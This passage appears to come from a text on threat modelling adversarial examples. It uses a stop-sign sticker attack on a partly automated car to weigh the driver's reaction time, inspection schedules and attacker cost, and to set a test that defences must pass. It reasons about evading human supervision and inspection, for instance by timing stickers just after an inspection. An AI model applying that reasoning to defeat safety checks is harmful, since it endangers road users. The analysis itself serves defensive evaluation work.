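The table fills this in for one case, in which an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign at a quiet junction to make a partly automated car drive through without stopping. The car approaches at 20 mph with a driver who is supposed to supervise it. The figures are invented except the viewing time, which follows from the speed.

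| Element | Stop-sign case |
|---|---|
| Observer | The supervising driver, and a council inspector |
| Task | The driver watches the road and the car's behaviour. The inspector checks that signs are legible and clean |
| Time | The driver has about 1.4 seconds over the last 40 feet. The inspector comes every 30 days and can take as long as necessary |
| Baseline | One sign in 20 has harmless stickers. Drivers take over at 2% of those signs |
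| Possible response | The driver can brake. The inspector removes any sticker |
| Attacker's cost | An evening's work, printed stickers, access to a similar model, and the risk that someone sees them at the sign |

The attacker may use any stickers that leave the word "stop" readable and that drivers respond to no more often than the 2% baseline. The rule does not limit how many pixels change or by how much. A defence passes if the car still stops at signs with these stickers. The test has to cover the car's whole approach to the sign, because a car that stores the signs it detects needs to detect this one only once.

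Even if the sign looks normal, the driver might notice that the car isn't slowing down, but may not have time to act. At 20 mph (8.9 m/s), a car needs 13.3 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 3 m/s², and 5.7 metres if it brakes hard at 7 m/s². If the car doesn't start braking gently when it should, the driver has about 0.85 seconds to realise that something is wrong and press the pedal before it is too late for hard braking to work. If few drivers manage that, noticing the car's behaviour will rarely prevent the harm, so it matters more whether the sign itself looks suspicious.

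The stickers stay up until the next inspection, which is 15 days away on average if the attacker puts them up on a random day. In 15 days they deceive as many cars as the fallen sign in the earlier example, because the sign deceived every car for one day and the stickers deceive one car in 15. An attacker who knows the schedule can put the stickers up right after an inspection and keep them up for 30 days. If the council inspected every week instead, knocking the sign over would deceive more cars than the stickers would.

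Nobody in a driverless taxi supervises the car, so the 2% limit no longer applies. The attacker could use a garish pattern, as long as no passer-by reported it and it stayed up until the next inspection.
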